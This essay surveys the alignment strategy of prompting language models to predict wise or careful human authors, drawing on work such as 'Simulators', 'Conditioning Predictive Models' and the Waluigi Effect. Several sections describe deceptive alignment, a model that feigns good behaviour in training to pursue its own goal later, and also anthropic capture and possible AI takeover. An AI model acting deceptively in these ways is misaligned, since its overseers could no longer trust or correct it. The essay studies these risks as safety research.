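# Prompting language models to predict wise and careful authors as an alignment strategy

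## Base models, prompts and the idea of predicting a good author

A language model predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train large models on books, web pages, forum threads and computer code, and a model with no further training will continue more or less any text it receives. One proposal for getting good behaviour from such a model is to give it the opening of a document whose most likely continuation would come from a wise, careful or expert author. By predicting that continuation, the model produces roughly what the author would have written. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

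### From prediction to assistant

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real documents. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure rewards truth, kindness, or doing what the user wanted.

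A network at this stage is a base model. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, in which they train it on dialogues and reinforce the replies they prefer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of the base model GPT-3, and compared how the two responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and more requests of the same form, while InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's continuation was reasonable because the prompt could easily have come from a list of similar requests.

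Post-training does not remove a model's ability to continue text as a base model would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. The model added a closing quotation mark and continued with Python notebook metadata, as if the request were a string in a file.

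A prompt works by narrowing what the model predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. The model's output is a sample from the text it predicts for a world where the prompt's text exists. They also count fine-tuning as conditioning when it restricts the original distribution in a similar way. In both cases, the condition is an observation conditional, which fixes what text appears but not what is true of the world that produced it.

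A language model often has to predict what people will say and do. Marks and colleagues show the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story plausibly, the model needs some understanding of what David wants, what Linda has not found out, and what sort of author is telling the story. A persona is the author or character whose words the model is predicting.

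### The author mixture

A prompt seldom settles who wrote it. A dermatologist could have typed a paragraph about a rash, and so could a worried parent or someone selling cream. An ideal predictor would weigh all of them:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(continuation | author, prompt)

The left side is the probability that the text continues in a particular way. On the right, P(author | prompt) is the probability that a given author wrote the prompt, and P(continuation | author, prompt) is the probability that this author, having written it, would continue in that way. Σ sums the products over all possible authors. By Bayes' rule, P(author | prompt) is proportional to how common such an author is in the corpus, multiplied by how likely that author would have been to write the exact words of the prompt.

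A made-up example shows how much a prompt can change a model's predictions. Suppose careful authors wrote 10% of the relevant text and answer a certain question correctly 95% of the time, while careless authors wrote the rest and answer it correctly 40% of the time. Given only the question, an ideal predictor is right about 46% of the time. If the question follows a paragraph that careful authors are fifty times more likely to write, the weight on careful authors rises from 10% to about 85%, and correct answers rise to about 87%. A second, independent paragraph that is equally strong evidence would raise the weight above 99%. Because the evidence multiplies, a fairly short text can move the prediction far from the corpus average.

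The equation comes from earlier work on how language models learn from examples in a prompt. GPT-3, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", puts most of its probability on "Polish", although its developers had not explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained this with the same equation, but with a hidden "concept" in place of the author. The examples make one concept (short biographies, which tend to run from name to nationality) much more likely than the others. The researchers proved, for a simplified kind of training text, that with enough examples the model's best guess becomes the one the right concept would give. The proof assumes that this concept differs from the others by enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt,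 which lists people in a way real documents rarely do. It also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly.

Andreas built a small example in which the author is the hidden variable. He generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. Some authors believed only the propositions in set A, some only those in set B, and some all of both, including those that contradicted each other. He then trained a small network on the documents without author labels. When he sampled from it, 31% of the new documents fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type, and the remaining 36% fitted only the type that believed both sets, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A simple linear classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average internal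 state of A-type documents, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, so he could make it write like an author with consistent beliefs even though its output as a whole was inconsistent.

The formula idealises what large models do. Andreas himself points to text in which a model contradicts itself within two sentences, which no single coherent author would write. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's forecast stays the same, on average, as it conditions on samples of its own predictions. Any exact Bayesian predictor must have this property when the order of the data carries no information. In three experiments they found violations of it. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not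 Bayesian.

The Bayesian account works better as an approximation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave post-trained models growing lists of answers written as a persona, such as a psychopath. They then fitted a Bayesian model with two hypotheses, that the persona was present or absent. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' behaviour on held-out data, but to get this fit they had to give each additional example less weight than exact Bayesian updating would. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) instead examined the internal state of a pretrained model and described it as a blend of three personas. Each persona had a coefficient of one third when the prompt was empty, and the correct persona's coefficient averaged 0.96 by the end of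 the demonstrations. However, nobody knows what prior over personas a real pretrained model starts from, so nobody can check the full equation against such a model.

Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable model simulates only one writer at a time, because what people write depends on where they are and what is happening around them. The formula's sum arguably runs over whole situations that could have produced the text, with the author as the most important part of each. On this evidence, the formula is a decent guide to the direction of a prompt's effect on a model but not to its exact size.

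### The argument for the strategy

The case for prompting a model with a good author in mind goes in four steps.

1. The training corpus contains a great deal of writing by careful, honest and decent people.
2. A model that predicts the corpus well must predict those people well, so it needs some working representation of how they reason and what they would refuse to do.
3. A prompt shifts weight between authors. If such a person would plausibly have written it and others would not, the model's continuation will be mostly theirs.
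4. The continuation therefore applies that person's judgment to whatever question the prompt raises, and nobody has had to write the judgment down as a goal.

The last step is why the strategy is attractive. A written goal for a machine tends to leave out things people care about, and a capable system that pursues the goal can harm those things. Decent people do not work from a complete written list either, but the corpus records how they handled a vast number of particular cases. If the model has learned the pattern in those cases, the prompt writer only has to refer to it.

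Writing a prompt that makes a model predict a good author is harder than it sounds. Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives a typical attempt. The prompt introduces Alice, who is smart and honest, never repeats common misconceptions, and is sitting in an Oxford library with an online encyclopaedia. Bob then asks her for the capital of France. Nardo reports that this normally works better than the bare question, because on the internet a reply is more likely to be correct when the text has introduced the speaker this way. But the model mixes every text-generating process that is consistent with the prompt, so Nardo describes the prompt writer's task as producing words that the unwanted processes would be very unlikely to produce. Praising a character does little to rule those processes out, because many writers who are neither wise nor careful also praise their characters.

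### Knowing and being disposed

The argument relies on a difference between what a model could predict a wise person would say and what it outputs by default. A base model asked which colour angers a bull may well answer "red", because people so often write that. Nardo notes that unlimited data and computing power would not fix this, since a perfect model of the internet would reproduce the internet's mistakes as often as they occur there. Marks and colleagues similarly note that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because such code is not always the most probable.

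OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations written by human labellers and on their rankings of model outputs. This took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, yet labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI suggested thinking of fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. This is encouraging about how much a base model can do, but less encouraging about relying on prompts to get it to do so.

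A model's knowledge of good conduct guarantees little about its behaviour. It has also learned how cruel and careless people write, and the text in its context determines which kind of author it imitates. A prompt sets this for only one document, and later text in that document can change it.

### Simulators

The best-known statement of this picture is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published on 2 September 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Writers on AI risk had mostly sorted advanced systems into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders, and tools. Janus argued that GPT models such as GPT-3 fit none of these categories, though they can imitate all of them, and proposed calling them "simulators". Janus called the characters and processes that appear in their text "simulacra". The idea had precursors,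 and janus quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to a chameleon soon after its release.

Janus explains the distinction with an analogy to physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student, under the same laws, passes. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 reflects the character that one prompt produced, and a different prompt may produce a character who answers correctly. A single answer is therefore not enough to establish the limits of the model's ability or its reliability.

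Janus also concluded that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability (the "prediction orthogonality thesis"). Improving the model's predictions therefore makes both honest and deceptive characters more convincing. Safety then depends on both the persona being good and the predictor doing nothing except predicting. Marks and colleagues keep the persona and the predictor distinct when they describe the assistant as a persona that post-training selects. They readily discuss the persona's beliefs and goals, as one would a fictional character's, but are more wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network that generates it.

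There are three main objections to the strategy of predicting a good author. First, the model may predict imagined virtue rather than real virtue, since many of the wise people in its training data were invented by writers who were no wiser than anyone else. Second, a model that only predicts human text would seem unable to produce better work or judgment than the humans who wrote it. Third, if the training data or the prompt makes an AI the most likely author, the model may predict AI-written text, with whatever faults that AI has.

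## The 2023 proposal to predict careful human researchers

In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues worked out in detail what people might ask a predictive model to write. They supposed that developers have a very capable model but no way to read out the information it has learned about the world, and looked for a safe way to use it. They proposed having it predict the most useful text that humans would write. Their running example is AI safety research. If a model could predict the papers that careful researchers would produce after years of work, people could read those papers now.

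Arun Jose and Adam Jermyn had both explored the idea in 2022, and Jermyn later co-wrote the 2023 paper. His essay *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* presents an extreme version called "Patient Research". The prompt describes a world that has strictly banned machine learning, where researchers spend thousands of years on an alignment scheme that a machine can verify. The ban keeps dangerous AI out of the predicted world. The long timescale means that if humans can solve alignment at all, the model should produce their solution. Jermyn thought this would work well with a perfect predictor. Since real predictors are imperfect, he then considered what changes if a prompt cannot describe a world very different from ours.

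A much smaller request might also be useful. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts one real researcher, given that the person slept well and is in a good mood. People's best and worst days differ a lot, so a model that predicted a long run of one person's best days could help with designing experiments and criticising arguments.

### The corpus as a camera

The 2023 proposal's picture of a language model starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A diamond sits in a vault, and developers have trained a model to predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, so that the model's prediction would be the same whether or not the diamond was still there. Anyone who chose actions by looking at the predicted pictures could end up with a world that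 only looked good on camera. Christiano and colleagues wanted to solve this by extracting the model's internal knowledge of where the diamond is, while the 2023 proposal tries to do without that step.

For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write things, websites publish them, and developers collect the pages, filter them and split them into tokens. A model that predicts the resulting text well needs some representation of both the world and this process. Given a prompt, it infers what sort of world would have produced that text, and then predicts what else the camera would record there.

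A model can also infer earlier events from later ones. If the news reports tomorrow that someone has found buried treasure in Toronto, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. These inferences depend on the information the model already has, so the effect of a prompt is hard to foresee, and the model may infer events that the prompt's writer didn't have in mind. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake and predict the rest of the text accordingly.

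Hubinger and colleagues meant this as a way of thinking about how a predictor might work, not as a description of the network's machinery. When a reader questioned the framing, one of them replied that they did not expect a model to carry out literal backward inference.

This example shows why a prompt can only be an observation conditional. A prompt writer can supply a page on which the camera shows a diamond, but cannot make the model take it as given that there is a diamond. An impostor can write what a wise person would write, just as the thief's screen can show a diamond that isn't there. This generalizes the objection about imagined virtue, because a prompt about a good person is only evidence that somebody wrote about one.

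### A title and a technical report

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the strategy with text-davinci-003, a post-trained model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. They prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and sampled at temperature zero, so that it always produced the most probable next token. The model produced a statement that there is no single solution, followed by general advice about defining goals and including ethical considerations. This was a reasonable prediction, because an article with that title in 2023 would not have contained a solution.

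They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's research organisation. This time the model wrote an introduction with an outline of the report's sections and the claim that the report "presents a full solution". Each sample was their first attempt, with no cherry-picking.

The example shows that naming a more credible source can change what kind of document a model produces, but not that the second document was better research. The sample printed in the paper promises a solution without giving one, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about whether it was the model's best attempt. The example established only that the model was now predicting an article that claims to solve alignment. The comparison also has only one output per prompt. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, so the change could reflect that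 training rather than a prediction about ARC's authors.

The base model davinci would have been a better test of the strategy, but adding ARC's name to the prompt did not seem to work there. Davinci did appear to treat the bare title as unlikely to introduce a real solution. In one sample, it continued the title into a sentence saying that a full solution "would require a lot of work". But at temperature zero it often repeated itself or reproduced memorised passages, so its failure with the ARC prompt is also weak evidence. An earlier draft used a future date instead of ARC's name, but Hubinger and colleagues removed that example after further tests convinced them that the effect was not clearly real.

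"The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might help to add observations to the prompt that a joke would be unlikely to produce. The prompt might show the book still online on several different days, along with detailed technical reviews and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 documents with such a title contains a real solution. An observation that is 100 times more likely to accompany a real solution than a false one raises the probability to about 1%. Two such observations raise it to about 50%, and three to about 99%, if they are independent. But a thorough hoaxer would fake all three together, and the second and third would then add very little. Even at 99%, the model still has to be capable of writing the solution.

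Adding many observations can also make a prompt so strange that it looks most like a text somebody wrote to get an answer out of a language model. The most likely continuation is then more of the prompt, much as GPT-3 continued a request about the moon landing with further requests. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that prompt writers can hide what they are doing from a very capable model. For example, a real document from the future might contain the prime factors of a number that nobody today can factor. The model could check such factors by multiplying them, but the prompt writer has no way to supply them. Hubinger and colleagues put more hope in a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the text were real, though they think it is quite uncertain whether training produces such a model.

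### Predicting the present or the future

Researchers in 2050 will presumably know more about alignment than researchers do now, so an obvious prompt is a page dated 2050 from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. To continue it faithfully, the model would have to work out a plausible course of research over the intervening decades. But any page in its training corpus dated after the training data ends was written earlier and dated ahead. A good predictor of that corpus could well treat the new page the same way, and write what someone today imagines 2050 will be like.

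Some informal tests suggested this. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when its instructions placed it in the future. Hubinger and colleagues also asked text-davinci-002, a model related to the one in the title example, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when nothing in the text itself indicated a particular year.

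The model's judgments were inconsistent, though. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100. It also accepted an article about Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. It may therefore not have been using dates consistently to judge authenticity. Hubinger and colleagues said that they "weakly" believed GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

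If the model predicts text from the present, a prompt about unusually good research describes a counterfactual present, a version of today's world in which the research already exists. This makes some dangers of predicting the future less likely, such as predicting text by powerful AI systems. However, the model will only predict work that somebody could plausibly do now, even if it is capable of better. A complete solution to alignment appearing this week would also be so surprising that the model might attribute it to something very strange, such as a hidden AI that is deceiving everyone. It might instead infer a milder explanation, such as alignment research having started earlier. Hubinger and colleagues did not commit to either the present or the future.

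They did think that training could make real predictions of the future possible. One method is to train on documents in date order, so that the model always has to predict something newer than what it has seen. But the gaps between batches are usually short, and skill at predicting the next hour may not carry over to predicting the next decade.

The other method is to attach the date and web address to every document in the corpus as metadata. Anyone can type "New York Times" in a prompt, but in training, the newspaper's address would have appeared in the metadata only for pages that really came from its site. A prompt writer could then fill in the Alignment Forum's address and a future date, and would be more likely to get the model's best prediction of such a page. Two independent researchers, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggested inserting the metadata at random points in each document,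 between special markers. People could then also examine the model's predictions by adding the opening marker to any text and seeing which date and source the model fills in.

Metadata is only evidence about a text's origin, so a model that has seen wrong labels in training will predict as though a label in a prompt might also be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to genuine metadata throughout training, even though users of the finished model would deliberately give it false dates. This works only if the model has learned to predict the training data specifically. A model that has learned to predict any text it is given, including prompts with invented dates, could discount the label.

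### Self-fulfilling predictions and anthropic capture

Accurate labels do not help when a prediction affects its own outcome. Suppose that investors ask a model for next year's price of a stock and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls; if it predicts a rise, they buy and the price rises. Either prediction can come true, and the training objective does not determine which one the model should make. The training data does not settle this either, because the documents were written before the model existed and its predictions could not have affected them. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model might choose the prediction most certain to come true once it is made, which would favour futures that are easy to predict. They point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so such futures need not be good. They consider prompts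 describing a world where people had promised to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produced a particular result, and it had. But that result would be rare, so the model might again infer a strange explanation for it, and other AI systems in the predicted world might still act on guesses about what the model would have said. They conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI at all.

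Anthropic capture is the worry that a model will treat its data as possibly coming from a computer simulation run by somebody else. A model might learn that its text comes from one physical process, the collection of web pages on Earth. It might instead learn a general method that considers every process that could have generated the text, including such a simulation. If the model gave that explanation enough weight, its output would depend on what it predicted the simulation's operators would do, and a future AI could run such simulations to influence it. A better prompt would not prevent this, since anything in a prompt could also appear in a simulation. An unlikely prompt increases the risk, because convenient coincidences are more common in a simulation than in ordinary life. Hubinger and colleagues expected that ruling out anthropic capture would require looking inside the model to see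 whether it had learned the general method.

### Why prediction might be easier to make safe

Despite these problems, Hubinger and colleagues thought prediction was the easiest objective for inner alignment, which means reliably getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on. They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and performs well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later.

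The argument compares how much information each kind of model has to store, assuming that training favours simpler solutions. Any model that performs well needs detailed knowledge of the world, so the models differ mainly in the length of their goals. "Satisfy human preferences" is a long goal even for a system that knows everything about people, because it has to specify which facts about them count as preferences and how to combine them. A deceptive model can have a very short goal and work out during training what its developers want to see, so it may be the simpler solution. "Output the most likely next token" is also short, so deception offers much less of an advantage in simplicity when prediction is the objective.

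The honest predictor and the deceptive model are closer in length once the camera, the part that specifies which text is being predicted, is included. An honest predictor has to store this specification, and the shortest version may be the general method that leads to anthropic capture. A deceptive model also needs a way to tell how well it is achieving its own goal, which adds to its length. Hubinger and colleagues suggested collecting training data by as simple a procedure as possible, to keep the honest predictor's specification short. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths in a real network, so the argument gives a reason for hope but no estimate of how likely training is to produce an honest predictor.

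Two features of pretraining supported the proposal. Pretraining rewards the model for one token at a time, so the model has no direct incentive to care about the distant future, as a deceptive model must. The model also has little reason, at least early on, to work out that it is a model in training. However, a good predictor of people needs the machinery for long-term planning, because people plan, and further training could redirect that machinery toward the model's own goals. Developers also cannot check predictions about researchers who never existed, because those researchers left no writing to compare them with.

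They were least sure about reinforcement learning. They named the optimistic view the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. On this view, the trained model is still a predictor, but it behaves as if it had received a particular prompt. They cited a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues as partial support. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities, measured by KL divergence. With this penalty, the ideal outcome of training is a Bayesian update of the base model, with the reward as the evidence.

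In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed that the same penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. This is compatible with Korbak's result, because a Bayesian update can still produce a bad model. A predictor that is uncertain about a person assigns some probability to things the person would never do, and a strong enough reward can favour exactly those things. A safe base model therefore does not guarantee a safe model after reinforcement learning, even when the penalty keeps the two close together.

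### The case that imitating humans is safe

Michael Cohen is considerably more optimistic about models that only imitate. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. Training a system to be indistinguishable from humans therefore pushes it away from this outcome. Anyone who predicts the opposite needs to explain carefully how the training goes wrong.

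*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2022) gives a formal counterpart to part of this proposal. It studies an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and sometimes hands control back to the human demonstrator. For any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the paper proves an upper bound on its probability with the imitator acting. The requests for help also quickly become rarer. The guarantee depends on having a real demonstrator to ask, which a model predicting researchers in a counterfactual 2050 lacks.

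Cohen and Hutter devote most of the 2025 paper to answering six arguments that an imitator could still cause extinction. Several of these arguments, including deceptive alignment, involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator for its own ends. They reply that a subroutine which exists because it helps with prediction has little reason to represent anything that happens after its computation ends. It has never observed its own choices affecting the outside world, so a model of the world that includes such effects would be needlessly complicated. They add that during training, the deceptive part of a network would do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that imitates humans, so training should gradually replace it with something simpler. They concede that this last point is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

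Another of the six is close to anthropic capture. It supposes that intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast data matching our world to steer any predictor that concludes they are the source. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that picks out our world directly explains the same data without the beings, so a predictor that gives simpler explanations more weight should favour it. Otherwise, they say, people ought to believe the same thing about their own lives. This is a good reply for a predictor of ordinary human behaviour, but it is less clear that it covers the case that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues, in which the prompt describes something so unlikely that the ordinary explanation has lost most of its advantage.

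The paper also considers a model that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that the story's human author does not know how to take over the world, so a good imitation will contain no working plan. The system is safe here because it is limited to what the people who wrote its training text could do. The 2023 proposal deliberately tries to exceed that limit. Hubinger and colleagues preferred prediction to plain imitation because a predictor might produce the work of people better than any in its training data, if a prompt implies that such people exist. To the extent that this succeeds, it weakens the simple argument for safety from what humans have done so far.

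Cohen and Hutter's argument has a gap too. Nobody has ever held total power, so the corpus contains no example of what a person would do with it, and a model that had the opportunity would be extrapolating. The argument is also about extinction, and many lesser harms are typical of humans. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper from the nonprofit LawZero, which works on safe AI predictors, warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's argument is most convincing for a system whose abilities, like its behaviour, are roughly human.

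### The limits that the proposal sets for itself

If asked, a model that predicts a helpful human will answer that it is human. This makes the strategy awkward for chatbots, which should be truthful about what they are. Hubinger and colleagues suggested predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers, though both make the prompt stranger. The chatbot industry's solution is to have the model answer as an AI. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was highly unsafe for a predictive model, because the AI it predicts might be unsafe.

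Hubinger and colleagues say that the method also stops working at some level of ability. It only works for tasks that some conceivable group of people could do, because anything beyond that suggests an AI author. The researchers hoped that the first models able to transform the world would fall below this level, and that people could use them to find a way to align the more powerful models that came next.

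Writing one prompt carefully also doesn't make the next one safe. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of the model's development team asking it about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or checking stock prices for the year they plan to retire. Either question could lead the model to predict a future full of manipulative AI. Other developers would soon have models of similar ability, and while training one is expensive, trying a reckless prompt costs almost nothing. The first developer to have such a model would need to use it quickly for something that made the world safer, while keeping its own staff from using it carelessly. Hubinger and colleagues count this among the largest difficulties of the approach.

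## Prompts that describe a perfect character

Nardo argues that adding more praise to a prompt can make a model's answers worse, even if it helps to say that the speaker is smart and honest. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* shows how far people take such praise with the example of Jane, who has an IQ of 9000, a computer of unlimited power, perfect honesty and complete benevolence. Nardo expects Jane to give worse answers than Alice, the woman in the Oxford library who is described only as smart and honest.

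Modest praise like Alice's can help because sincere writers sometimes introduce a real person as smart and honest. They never say that someone has an IQ of 9000, which would be almost 600 standard deviations above the average. Such claims appear in fiction and jokes, and intelligence in fiction differs from real intelligence. Nardo quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that a "genius" in mainstream fiction wins at chess, talks in technobabble and is often clueless about friendship. These characters also make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it. Jane is therefore more likely than Alice to invent a gadget in the story, but less likely to give a correct blueprint for it.

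As an invented example, suppose that before any description, 70% of the model's weight is on sincere text, where speakers answer correctly 90% of the time, and 30% is on fiction, where they answer correctly 50% of the time. The expected accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. A modest description that is equally likely in both kinds of text leaves accuracy at 78%. If the description is three times as likely in sincere text as in fiction, accuracy rises to 85%.

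Suppose that Jane's description is 100 times more likely to appear in fiction than in sincere text. The weights become 0.7 for sincere text and 30 for fiction, so sincere text has only about 2% of the total and accuracy falls to about 0.51. Making Jane more impressive would not raise accuracy much, because even if sincere texts with such a description were right 99% of the time, the overall figure would still be about 0.51.

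The example treats all fiction alike, and even a bad film usually gets the capital of France right, so any loss of accuracy should appear mainly on harder questions. One reader complained that Nardo had not tested either kind of praise experimentally. *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025) later found that expert personas do not improve factual accuracy, although "expert" is a much milder description than Jane's.

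### Telling the model that the story is true

A prompt cannot ensure that its narrator is reliable by saying so. Nardo considers a prompt that opens by declaring the story "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual", and explains its failure with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's remark "il n'y a pas de hors-texte" (there is no outside-text). An outside-text is something like a preface, which readers are supposed to take as a reliable statement about the book. In a prompt, the declaration is just more text, and plenty of novels and hoaxes also open with claims that they are true.

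In the example above, the declaration would have to be about 43 times as likely in sincere text as in fiction to make the two equally probable again. It is probably more likely in fiction, because people who write honest reports seldom say that they are doing so.

One of Nardo's readers suggested that developers put a special token, found nowhere on the internet, in front of training text they knew to be true. A prompt writer could then use the token as a real outside-text. The 2023 proposal's metadata and the quality labels some developers attach to training text rely on a similar idea. The reader doubted that the token would keep its meaning on questions much harder than the ones developers could check. A model might learn that the token marks whatever the checkers believed.

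### Demonstration and corroboration

A prompt can also show good answers without praising anyone. In the same example, a sincere speaker is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as a fictional one to give each correct answer. If the prompt contains three correct answers and no praise, the weight on sincere text rises from 70% to 93%, and the expected accuracy of the next answer rises to 0.87. If the same three answers follow Jane's description, accuracy only rises from 0.51 to 0.55. Assuming the answers are independent pieces of evidence, it takes seven correct ones for sincere text to regain most of the weight, so deleting the description would be easier.

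Demonstrating a quality has an advantage over describing it, because the text itself then has the quality. Anyone can write that Jane is a brilliant mathematician, but writing a difficult proof takes some mathematical ability. The examples have to distinguish good authors from bad ones, however. A correct answer is not evidence of care if a careless author would also have given it. The prompt writer also has to find or write the examples, which is easy for ordinary good work but impossible for work better than anything anyone has done.

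Corroborating evidence, like the reviews Hubinger and colleagues wanted to put around their imagined textbook, can help in some cases where demonstration fails, and it works best for modest claims. If a programmer posts a fix on a forum and two strangers reply that it worked, their replies are decent evidence that the fix is good, and better evidence than praise for the programmer. But a novelist writing about Jane would also invent her exam results, prizes and admiring colleagues.

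### Real and portrayed virtue

Jane's benevolence raises the same problem as her intelligence, but here the problem is harder to notice. A prompt that says "a wise person replied" fits three kinds of text, and the strategy needs the first. In the first, the author is wise, like a hospice nurse with excellent judgment who answers letters from strangers. In the second, someone else calls the author wise, as when a publicist writes an introduction for a columnist. The columnist's judgment may be ordinary, and the introduction is evidence mainly about the publicist. In the third, a novelist writes the advice of a character whom readers take to be wise, such as Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings*.

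A writer can portray better judgment than their own, up to a point. A novelist can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, ask friends about it, and cut the versions that sound foolish. People also often know how to behave better than they do, so an impatient writer may describe a patient person very well. But a writer can't supply an insight that they don't have. In a story about engineering, readers can see that the blueprint is missing. In a story about a moral choice, the plot can hide the gap, because the writer also decides how the advice turns out. If an old teacher tells the hero to forgive his brother, the novelist can make the brother reform whether or not the advice was wise.

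A model that imitates such a character well may leave out things it could otherwise have said. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a model that denies all knowledge of DNA when playing Darwin in 1882. Darwin's ignorance is easy to spot because readers know roughly when he lived. But if the model plays a sage whose creator never thought about, for example, the interests of people outside the sage's village, the reader has no similar clue to what is missing.

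Errors in moral advice are generally harder to detect than errors of fact. Someone who builds a bridge from a wrong calculation will probably find out, but someone who follows bad advice about a marriage sees only one outcome, perhaps years later, and never learns what would have happened otherwise. People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Readers therefore judge moral advice largely by whether it sounds wise, which is exactly the impression a novelist tries to produce when writing a wise character. Mistaken moral advice that reads well can keep gaining admirers for a century, whereas programmers on a forum will post corrections under a wrong answer.

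This weakens demonstration as a remedy. A prompt writer has to choose examples of wise advice by their own sense of what sounds wise. If a skilled imitator would have produced the same examples, they don't distinguish the imitator from a wise author.

### When selecting harder stops helping

In all of these cases, the prompt writer selects text by how good its author appears, and hopes the author really is that good. Thomas and Kwa (2023) analysed this kind of selection mathematically in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the measurement as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V, and ask how much V to expect after selecting cases with very high U.

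Whether selecting for higher scores keeps increasing true value depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If value and error both follow normal distributions, extreme cases of either are so rare that a high score usually contains some of each. (For a normal variable that is already four standard deviations above average, the chance that it is also above five is less than 1%.) Selecting for higher scores then always brings more true value, though less than the scores suggest. If the error has a heavy tail, large errors become rare much more slowly than large true values, so a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value rises at first but eventually falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

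An invented example shows the turning point. Authors' ability is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average. In 999 out of 1,000 texts, the author appears exactly as able as they are. The remaining text is by a randomly chosen author who appears to exceed any threshold of ability.

| Minimum apparent ability | Selected texts that are accurate | Average real ability |
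|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 96% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.1 |

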